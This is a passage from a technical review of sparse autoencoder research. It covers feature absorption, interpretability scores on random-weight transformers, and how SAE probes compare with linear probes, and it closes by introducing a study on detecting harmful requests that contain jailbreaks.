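The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, as "elephant" occurs only with E, while keeping it active on 5% of inputs. This change alone caused absorption in the SAE. The encoder for the general latent had a negative weight on the specific feature, and the decoder for the specific latent included the general feature's direction. The two features that were still independent were unaffected.

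In a second test, the strength of the general feature varied slightly from input to input. The table shows how the two latents responded in each test.

| General feature's strength | General feature, actual strength | Specific feature, actual strength | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Varying | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
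| Varying | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Varying | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 |

The second row matches the elephant calculation almost exactly. The last three rows show what the researchers call partial absorption. The specific latent always adds the two features in the same proportion, so it can't represent a change in the strength of only one. The general latent fires weakly to make up the difference, and doesn't fire when there is none. Bloom had suggested this explanation in the earlier discussion, after seeing main latents fire weakly in Gemma, and had hoped toy models would test it.

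Absorption also occurred when the specific feature sometimes appeared without the general one. When the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time, a weak L1 penalty reduced the general latent's strength to 0.61 on inputs with both features, and a penalty four times as strong reduced it to zero. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption in a similar experiment. Because it allows only a fixed number of active latents, using one latent instead of two lets another be active.

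These experiments could have shown that the explanation was wrong, and they isolated co-occurrence as the cause in a way that no experiment on Gemma could. They took very little computing power, but someone had to suspect co-occurrence and build data in which it could be switched on and off.

The toy models also suggested a partial remedy, which was to make the encoder and decoder use the same weights. With tied weights, a latent cannot detect "E but not elephant" and add "E" to the reconstruction. Tying removed absorption from the toy models, even with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was imperfect in that case. A follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, reported that SAEs with tied weights still seemed to show absorption, or something similar, when trained on Gemma 2 2B. In toy settings, tying failed when there were fewer latents than true features.

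In 2024, a reader pointed out that SAEs had originally used tied weights, and that Anthropic had been among those who argued in 2023 for separating them because the encoder and decoder then learned different directions. One of the researchers replied that absorption would produce exactly this difference, which made the difference look like a symptom of a fault.

### What the public SAEs contributed

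Most of the SAEs the team studied were already public. Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind had released them in August 2024 as part of Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues tested more than 200 of these SAEs, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, and published their findings in September.

Gemma Scope made it possible to test whether a better choice of width or sparsity would remove absorption, which a single SAE could not have shown. The collection covered many combinations, and none of them removed it. The small team also didn't have to train its own SAEs, which probably made the discovery faster.

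But the discovery did not depend on having 200 SAEs. The "short" example came from one SAE of modest width, and the SAEs that the team trained on Qwen and Llama each needed only one graphics card. Other researchers had access to the same collection, and Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that some had already noticed that latents had lower recall than expected, but had not explained why.

The choice of task made absorption detectable. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, but those texts can't show where it should have fired and didn't. Finding the missing cases requires an independent list of where the feature occurs. For first letters, a complete list comes directly from the spelling, and the probes showed that the first-letter information was available to the model on the words that the latent missed.

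Recognizing absorption therefore depended mainly on insight. Tooling also mattered, because measuring recall over a whole vocabulary and ablating thousands of latents required a program, but the team assembled that pipeline specifically for its question. Scale supported only the claim that tuning width and sparsity would not be enough. Bricken and colleagues also had an independent list, the Unicode blocks, which shows that a good test is not enough if researchers have a comfortable explanation for its failures.

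### Two objections

Readers of the team's announcement raised two doubts about how much the finding mattered. One reader worried that spelling was an unusual case, because models never receive letters directly and so might store spelling differently from other knowledge.

A member of the team replied that absorption should appear wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones, such as "noun" with "dogs" and "cats", but said this still needed an experiment. Bloom also cited meta-SAEs, which had found parts within latents that included many properties besides first letters. The loss argument supports the team because it doesn't depend on spelling, but in September 2024 absorption in other features was still only a prediction.

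The other reader asked why absorption counts as a fault. If a latent responds to "starts with E, but not elephant", the SAE may be fine and the label wrong, in which case researchers need better labels rather than better SAEs.

The reply was that absorption makes it harder to trace how a model does something. An explanation of spelling should need only one latent for E, but with absorption it also needs separate latents for "elephant", "Europe" and possibly many other words.

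The label "E but not elephant" accurately describes when the latent fires, but it is wrong about what the latent contributes, because the decoder direction still stands for E in general. The exceptions also differ from one SAE to the next, so the list of them describes the SAE and not the language model. And a researcher can write the corrected label only after finding the exceptions. That is feasible for spelling, but nobody has a complete list of deceptive texts for checking a latent that seems to detect deception.

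### From a finding to a routine test

The versions of *A is for Absorption* show that the team came to see absorption, at first an unexpected obstacle in an evaluation, as the paper's subject. A workshop version had "Spelling Tasks" in its title and presented first letters as a case study in evaluating SAEs. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version begins instead with general features that split into finer ones, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry".

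Meanwhile, absorption had become a standard measurement. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight metrics into one suite, *SAEBench*, and used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Bloom and Chanin were among the contributors. The suite's absorption metric replaces ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. It projects each latent's contribution onto the probe's direction and measures how much of the total comes from latents other than the main ones. If an activation extends 10 units along the probe for E, and the main latent supplies 4 of them while the "elephant" latent supplies 5, the new metric can count this as partial absorption. The original metric would not have counted it, because the main latent still fired.

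Karvonen and colleagues extended the absorption metric to cover partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once, after manual inspection revealed cases that the original metric missed. The new version doesn't use ablation, so it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information.

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues had developed, did best on absorption. Training requires each of its nested dictionaries to reconstruct the activations by itself. Suppose the smallest one has room for an E latent but not an elephant latent. If the E latent doesn't fire on "elephant", the smallest dictionary loses the whole E component, which adds 1 to its squared error. Absorption would save only 0.12 in the penalty, so the E latent has to keep firing.

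Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. A researcher or program that selected designs by those measures would have rejected the one that best addressed feature absorption. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on the suite's tests of how well SAEs separate concepts grew with dictionary width.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a related fault, hedging, that affects narrow SAEs when features are correlated. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words starting with E but none for "elephant", and that elephants make up 20% of the E words. If the latent always writes only the E direction, e, the average squared error is 0.2. If it also writes some of the elephant direction, n, for a total of e + 0.2n, the error on elephants falls from 1 to 0.64, the error on other E words rises from 0 to 0.04, and the average drops to 0.16. Training for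 low error therefore favors mixing some of the elephant direction into the E latent. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as dictionaries widen, whereas hedging comes from the pressure for accurate reconstruction when there are too few latents. Matryoshka SAEs contain narrow dictionaries by design, so protecting them against absorption may expose them to hedging.

### Absorption outside spelling

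Most tests of absorption in 2026 still use first letters. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another design for hierarchical features, evaluates it with the first-letter task and keeps the original F1 threshold of 0.03. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits several SAEBench metrics but leaves out absorption, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

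In an independent check on first letters, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that absorption increases as SAEs become wider and sparser. But in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. These SAEs had never learned a proper latent for the letter. Low recall is therefore not enough to establish absorption without also finding an absorbing latent.

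Work on other kinds of concept has only begun. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter benchmark to families of concepts and applies it to SAEs trained on GPT-2. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M. One family is fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members.

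*HiPACE* uses the word "absorption" for something different, as it acknowledges. In the elephant example, a specific latent takes over from a general one. Zhang and colleagues ask when a general direction will replace the specific ones. In their model, each member of a family combines a shared direction with a direction of its own, scaled by α. If k members are active at once, representing each separately costs λk. Representing only the shared direction costs λ plus a squared error of α²k. The shared direction is cheaper when

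λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 0.2 when α² is 0.1 and two members are active. The shared direction never has an advantage when only one member is active, whereas an "elephant" feature can absorb "starts with E" on its own.

On WordNet families that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing, the structure of the SAEs' decoders followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not produce this result. The researchers had originally planned to score individual examples, but those scores depended mostly on family size, so they developed the family-level measure on other data before running the final test. Their results indicate that hierarchies of meaning affect how SAEs allocate their latents, but do not show how often a latent for "fruit" fails to activate on "apple".

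## Interpretability scores on networks with random weights

Chanin and colleagues could use spelling to list every word on which a latent should fire. Most concepts have no such list, so researchers usually judge latents by their auto-interpretability scores. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers reported in an appendix that latents from a transformer with shuffled weights could score higher than latents from a trained one. In January 2025, a team at the University of Bristol published a whole paper on a similar finding.

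Both teams used a network with random weights as a control. Such a network has learned nothing, but it still turns text into activations, and an SAE can still find patterns in them. Those patterns come from the text and the network's design. If latents from this network score as well as latents from a trained one, the score does not measure what the trained network learned. The trained network's latents may still be meaningful, but their scores can't establish that.

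Adebayo and colleagues had used this control on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. When the team replaced trained weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced very similar maps. Those methods behaved much like edge detectors, which find the same edges in a picture regardless of what the classifier has learned.

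### The shuffled transformer of 2023

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer. Each matrix kept the same numbers, so any difference in the results had to come from how training had arranged them. The team trained an SAE on the shuffled transformer and compared its latents with those in A/1.

For the auto-interpretability scores, Anthropic's language model Claude explained each latent from up to 49 text examples, then predicted the latent's firing on about 540 other tokens. The median score was higher for the shuffled transformer than for A/1.

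When the team plotted all the scores, the shuffled transformer's latents formed two groups. Latents in the first group each fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Latents in the second fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as LaTeX or computer code, and the team could not make much sense of them. A/1 also had single-token latents, but the shuffled transformer had more, and its single-token latents fired only on their token even when they fired weakly.

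A latent like this is very easy to score. Claude needs almost nothing beyond the explanation "fires on the word 'nature'", but with an explanation such as "fires on 'the' in mathematical prose" it has to decide whether each passage is mathematical enough. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those in A/1 scored higher than those from the shuffled transformer, which did about as well as polysemantic neurons.

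An invented example shows how a median can hide this. Suppose 60 of a random network's 100 latents respond to single tokens and score 0.80, while the other 40 score 0.10. A trained network has 30 single-token latents that score 0.75 and 70 more complex ones that score 0.50. The median is 0.80 for the random network and 0.50 for the trained one, even though the trained network's complex latents score far higher than the random network's other 40. The trained network has the higher average, 0.575 compared with 0.52, but this small gap understates the difference between the two networks.

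### Why the conclusion was reassuring

Two other tests favoured A/1. In the first, Claude used its explanation of a latent to judge which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Its median accuracy was 74% for latents in A/1, 53% for ordinary neurons and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled transformer's latents. In the second, the manual rating on a 14-point scale, some of the shuffled transformer's latents scored zero, and the rest formed a group with higher scores, though still below those of A/1's latents.

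Both tests depend on a latent's effect on the model's output, and shuffled weights can't produce sensible effects. The first test was therefore bound to give about 50%. In the manual rating, three of the 14 points are for effects on the output that fit the interpretation. A latent from the shuffled transformer could not earn those points, so even one that fired in a perfectly clear pattern could score at most 11, below the median of 12 for A/1.

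The effects on output are still good evidence for the trained model's latents. An SAE learns only from activations, not from what the rest of the model does with them. If a latent fires on Arabic script and also makes Arabic tokens more likely, that match must come from the model. Bricken and colleagues used this argument, along with their failure to interpret the shuffled transformer's more complex latents, to conclude that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

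This was a reasonable answer to the team's question of whether latents provide information about the model or only about the data. The higher median raised a separate question, whether the score could be trusted. In the main text, the team presented the scores as evidence that latents are more interpretable than neurons, and called automated interpretability "a strong contender" for recognising good features. The appendix contained a reason to doubt this, but the team treated it as a quirk they could explain.

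### Five sizes of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took up the question in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams. Each SAE saw 100 million tokens of text and had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations, with 32 active at a time. The team compared the trained models with four altered versions:

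- The first had new random weights throughout, drawn from normal distributions with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.
- The second was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output.
- The third had the weights with which Pythia's developers had started training.
- The fourth kept all the trained weights, but received fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurred.

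The fourth version was a negative control, because the same word never had the same vector twice. The team expected auto-interpretability to do no better than chance on it.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write the explanations. In their scoring method, called fuzzing, a program marks tokens in a text, including some where the latent didn't fire, and the language model uses the explanation to decide which marks are correct. They summarised its answers with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

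At every size, the models with random weights scored much closer to the trained models than to the noise control. Standard reconstruction measures followed broadly the same pattern. Loss recovered was uninformative, because a model with random weights predicts very badly with or without an SAE. In the largest model, the trained version's scores even seemed to fall in later layers.

Pythia's original starting weights gave results further from the trained model's than newly drawn random weights did. Heap and colleagues had matched the new weights to the trained ones in size, and they suspected that the starting weights' results differed more because weights change in size during training. If they had tested only the starting weights, they might have mistaken a difference in size for a sign of learning.

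### A measure that did differ

The team suspected that the latents differed in a way that the scores missed, so they measured how widely each latent's firing was spread over the vocabulary. They took the texts on which a latent fired most strongly and computed the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is a token's share of the latent's total activation. If a latent fires on only one token, H is 0. With logarithms to base 2, H is 3 if the activation is divided equally among eight tokens.

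In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the models with random weights, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Their latents responded to one or a few tokens, even in later layers.

In the published examples, a latent in layer 20 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with random weights fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". With random weights but trained embeddings, a latent in layer 28 fired on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". The explanations did not mention these simple rules, and the one for the "Stark" latent described it as nouns for people or entities with authority. One latent from the trained model was also unimpressive. It fired on "in JDK" and on part of a file path, and its explanation was a long list of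 punctuation and grammatical elements.

The random networks' latents respond to something that really is in the text, such as "Stark", but that is no evidence of what a network has learned to do with it. Heap and colleagues therefore argued that many latents probably reflect the statistics of the text and the model's architecture, and that interpretability researchers should routinely use random networks as a control.

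### Why a random network has readable latents

Heap and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose an activation is 2d₁ + 5d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of two features. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 2Wd₁ + 5Wd₂. The directions have changed, but the result is still a sum of two directions with strengths 2 and 5. An SAE can look for the new directions as it would for the old ones.

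The second explanation is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure. The team tested this with artificial activations that combined 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed these activations through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. They repeated this with normally distributed noise of the same mean and spread for comparison.

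Before the MLP, the SAEs represented the artificial activations much more sparsely than the noise at the same reconstruction quality. After the MLP, the gap was much smaller, so a random MLP seems to give its outputs a fairly sparse structure whatever the input. Real word vectors and Pythia's own embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through one.

The team left open which explanation matters more in full transformers, but the noise control suggests that the first matters more for auto-interpretability. Structure that a network creates out of noise has no connection to the words in the text, so it might improve reconstruction but would not help anyone use a description to predict when a latent fires. That prediction requires each token to have a consistent vector, as it did in all three versions with random weights.

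### What the new title concedes

The revised version appeared in January 2026 and was a paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Heap and colleagues had renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title limits the claim to the scores. Many readers could take the old title, which made a claim about SAEs, to mean that SAEs find the same kind of thing in any network.

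An added analysis supports the narrower claim. Heap and colleagues plotted each latent's entropy against its score in the largest model. With random weights, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens generally had worse explanations. This tendency was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. They concluded that only transformers trained on language produce these more complex latents, and that aggregate scores obscure the difference. Bricken and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the latents in 2023.

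For the revision, the team also tested whether the original result came from poor training. They trained some SAEs on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million, repeated the smallest model's measurements with five random seeds, and added a second scoring method. The overall pattern stayed the same.

Stronger evidence against the scores came from the trained 1-billion-parameter model. An SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. The scores were still somewhat sensitive to SAE quality, since an SAE trained on only 1 million tokens scored much worse in later layers.

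According to the revision, the 2023 scores distinguished effectively between random and trained models. This is true of the manual ratings and the output-token test, but the shuffled transformer scored higher than the trained one on predicting firing, the closest equivalent to Heap and colleagues' own measure.

### Known features that SAEs miss

Running an SAE on a random network tests whether a score depends on what the network learned, but not whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues examined the latter in 2026, first with artificial data and then with SAEs that had random parts.

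Their artificial activations had 100 dimensions and contained 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. The team gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0, an advantage nobody has with a real model. They tried TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent learns its own threshold for firing.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. It is unsurprising that they missed the rarest features, which occurred about once in 300,000 inputs. But in a simpler test where all features were equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variation and recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK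 recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in that simpler test, so the task was possible. The team credits TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input. It thinks this advantage is specific to artificial data, because TopK SAEs with random parts also did well on a real model. That inference is weak. If the usual metrics don't distinguish learned latents from random ones, as the team argues in the same paper, similar scores on those metrics can't show that TopK failed to recover a real model's features.

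### SAEs with frozen random parts

For the tests on real models, the team trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE is trained. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, training can change the decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

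The third version came from watching a normal training run. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variation, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. The team suspected that SAEs get much of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately one latent identifies a concept, such as a text's topic, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

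| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random parts can do well on probing partly because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

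### How close the random versions came

The paper's abstract states that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but it uses different baselines for different metrics. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on causal editing, while the causal editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. None of the three restricted versions matched the trained SAE on every metric.

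The team also ran significance tests, using three random seeds per SAE across three layers of two models. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With so few seeds, a result that isn't significant is poor evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can combine 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Random directions typically reach only a few hundredths. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of being able to match a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

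Their further tests partly address this point. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned part can be at most 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so these scores don't depend much on the extra freedom.

The results for Llama 3 8B show another problem with causal editing. One SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variation and its latents were no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on this metric, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Near-ties at this level are therefore weak evidence about the frozen SAEs, though they support the paper's wider claim that the metric is a poor guide.

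Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that single SAE latents need not mean anything as long as groups of them do, and point out that researchers label and steer latents one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with the best five latents instead of one. For the SAEs in the table, the trained version's lead over the best frozen version grew from 0.03 to 0.05. The team calls this gap marginal, but the increase gives the objection some support.

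Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim in the same way, but Korznikov and colleagues still cite their paper, under its old title, for the broader claim that SAEs find features in transformers with no learned structure.

### What the discovery depended on

The first discovery depended on the insight to run Anthropic's scoring pipeline on a shuffled network, since the pipeline would not have revealed the artifact otherwise. The contribution statement credits Adly Templeton with creating that network. The discovery did not depend on scale, because the model had one layer. Bricken and colleagues also explained most of the artifact at once, by looking at the whole distribution of scores and asking what the high-scoring latents had in common.

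Fifteen months later, Heap and colleagues recognized that the score itself was the problem. Their larger models showed that the fault was not limited to one-layer transformers, but the smallest Pythia would have been enough to reveal it. Entropy is easy to compute automatically, but someone first had to suspect that the random networks' latents were too simple. The noise control then gave that explanation a test it could have failed. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics card for each SAE, and their main contribution was choosing which parts to freeze.

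In this case the automated tool failed. A program that searched for the highest median score in 2023 would have ranked the shuffled transformer above the trained one, and more runs would only have strengthened that result. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train the three frozen versions with the same data and settings, use several seeds where possible and report the gap on each metric separately. Once someone has chosen the control, a program could do all of this without supervision.

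## Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Since random networks can earn good interpretability scores, researchers need other ways to judge SAEs. One is to compare them with existing tools on a practical task, and several teams chose probing. Early results slightly favoured SAEs, but most of the advantage disappeared when researchers improved the competing methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that fundamental SAE research was no longer a priority.

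### Why probing looked like a fair test

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 weights. With only 20 labelled examples, training can almost always find weights that separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many of these solutions rely on coincidences in the examples and fail on new text.

An SAE might avoid this problem. Suppose one latent fires on the names of basketball players. Training a probe for basketball players then only requires finding that latent and setting a threshold, which should take few examples. A few wrong labels should do little harm, because the probe has too few weights to fit them. The probe should also keep working on unfamiliar kinds of text if the latent still fires there.

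SAEs are also at a disadvantage because the encoder computes latents from the activation. The latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, and reconstruction errors show that they usually contain less. With plenty of clean data, a probe on raw activations should do better, so researchers looked for an SAE advantage in harder conditions.

### Two encouraging results

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) describes preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. The researchers trained some classifiers on raw activations and others on SAE latents. To cover a whole prompt, they used max-pooling, which records each latent's highest activation on any token.

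Max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on artificial prompts, while raw activations were slightly ahead on prompts from humans. Latents had their clearest advantage on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean or encoded in base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations (guessing would give 0.5). But the comparison covered only one task, and the SAE's training data included a lot of biology. The team called raw activations a strong baseline.

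Soon afterwards, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets in a two-week project supervised by Neel Nanda. In their first post, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When they corrupted 30% of the training labels, SAE probes beat the baselines on about 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

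In these results, SAE probes usually did not beat simple probes when the labels were clean. The post counts as the first evidence of the negative result, although it presented the findings as good news.

### 113 datasets and a fair way to choose

By February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had reversed their conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they ran tests on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were easy, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and others were hard, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page.

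They built an SAE probe in four steps:

1. Run Gemma 2 9B on each text and take the activation at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary probes had done best.
2. Use a Gemma Scope SAE to convert the activation into latents.
3. Compare each latent's average strength on positive and negative training examples, and keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, to those latents.

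The baselines, which used raw activations, included logistic regression and four other standard methods, such as a small neural network and a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest training examples. The team compared the two approaches under ordinary conditions and then under four harder ones.

| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
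| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test text translated, reworded or otherwise changed, on eight datasets | Often worse |

For scarce and imbalanced data, the team used a selection method they called the "quiver of arrows". It imitates a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data, which is separate from the training and test data, and uses the one that scores best. The team chose the best baseline by its validation score and recorded its test score, then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. The change in test score shows how much SAE probes help someone who has to choose a method without seeing the test answers.

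Adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner chooses from can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who picks the method with the higher validation score gets 0.87 on the test instead of 0.89. Under ordinary conditions, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. In the harder conditions, SAE probes were selected for as many as 40 datasets but still produced no meaningful improvement.

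*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when Kantamneni and Engels took the best test score from either approach. Suppose two equally good probes each independently score 0.77 or 0.83 on a small test, with equal probability. The better of the two scores is 0.83 three times out of four, so it averages 0.815, though each probe averages only 0.80. Choosing by validation score instead removed the apparent gain, because they could no longer reliably tell which method would win.

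With label noise and shifted data, the validation examples don't resemble the test examples, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one test with shifted data, the team translated English sentences into French. A latent that detected the phrase "living room" in the English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99 reached only 0.64 on the translations. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

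A program could run this sweep unattended. Scale mattered too, because a single dataset could have given either answer, as Anthropic's had. But an earlier sweep over more than 60 datasets had led the same two people to the opposite conclusion. Deciding how to choose between probes improved the method, and the contribution statement credits that idea to Engels.

### A stronger way to read the whole prompt

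The team also tried to reproduce Anthropic's result by max-pooling latents over the whole prompt. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, this rose to 19.6%.

The comparison was no longer even, because the baselines still used only the last token. Anthropic had also max-pooled its raw activations, but max-pooling doesn't suit raw activations. If concepts are directions in activation space, taking the maximum of each coordinate separately may produce a vector that doesn't correspond to anything in the text. For example, max-pooling the activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3) gives (3, 3), which is at right angles to both.

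Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a probe that learns which tokens matter. It has two lists of weights, q and v. If xₜ is the activation at token t, the probe computes

score = Σ aₜ(xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σ exp(xₛ · q)

The first list determines how much attention each token gets, and the second determines which property is measured there. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, with xₜ · q equal to 0, 0 and 2.08. The exponentials are about 1, 1 and 8, so the tokens get weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If only the third token contains the property, and xₜ · v is 5 there and 0 at the other two, the score is 4. A plain average over the tokens would give 1.67.

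The team then let both methods use either the last token or the whole prompt, and the SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage of SAEs had therefore come from using more tokens, though the win rate was still above the original 2.2%. The comparison covered only 60 datasets, so the drop represents about half a dozen of them.

No metric showed that the baseline was too weak. To find that out, someone had to ask what else could explain the higher score and then build a competing baseline. Anthropic had suggested attention-based pooling in its note as a possible improvement for both kinds of classifier but had not tried it.

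### Finding faults in datasets

Some of the most appealing early results were about the datasets. In one dataset, each text was labeled as written by a human or by ChatGPT. A single latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The team found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A probe could therefore score well without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

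Kantamneni and Engels at first thought only an SAE could have revealed this. Nanda suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over text from the Pile to see which tokens it responded to most strongly. Across 2.8 million tokens, the probe responded most strongly to punctuation, so this baseline exposed the same flaw. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this kind of work, because tools for browsing latents already existed. They also thought Nanda's method might miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important.

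Another latent seemed to detect mistakes in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones.

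The latent and the ordinary probe had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, with the language models' votes as the answers. Since the latent did better where CoLA's labels were wrong, perhaps because it had never been fitted to them, it must have done worse where they were right. For example, if a quarter of the labels were wrong, a lead of 15 percentage points on those sentences would be cancelled by a deficit of 5 points on the rest.

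Kantamneni and Engels report that promising results repeatedly faded once they worked hard on a baseline. They found this discouraging, since they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also compared eight SAE designs released since 2023. Newer designs were better at reconstruction, but their slight improvement at probing was not statistically significant.

### Harmful requests under unfamiliar jailbreaks

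Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, which was detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. The study isn't fully independent of the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda contributed to both.

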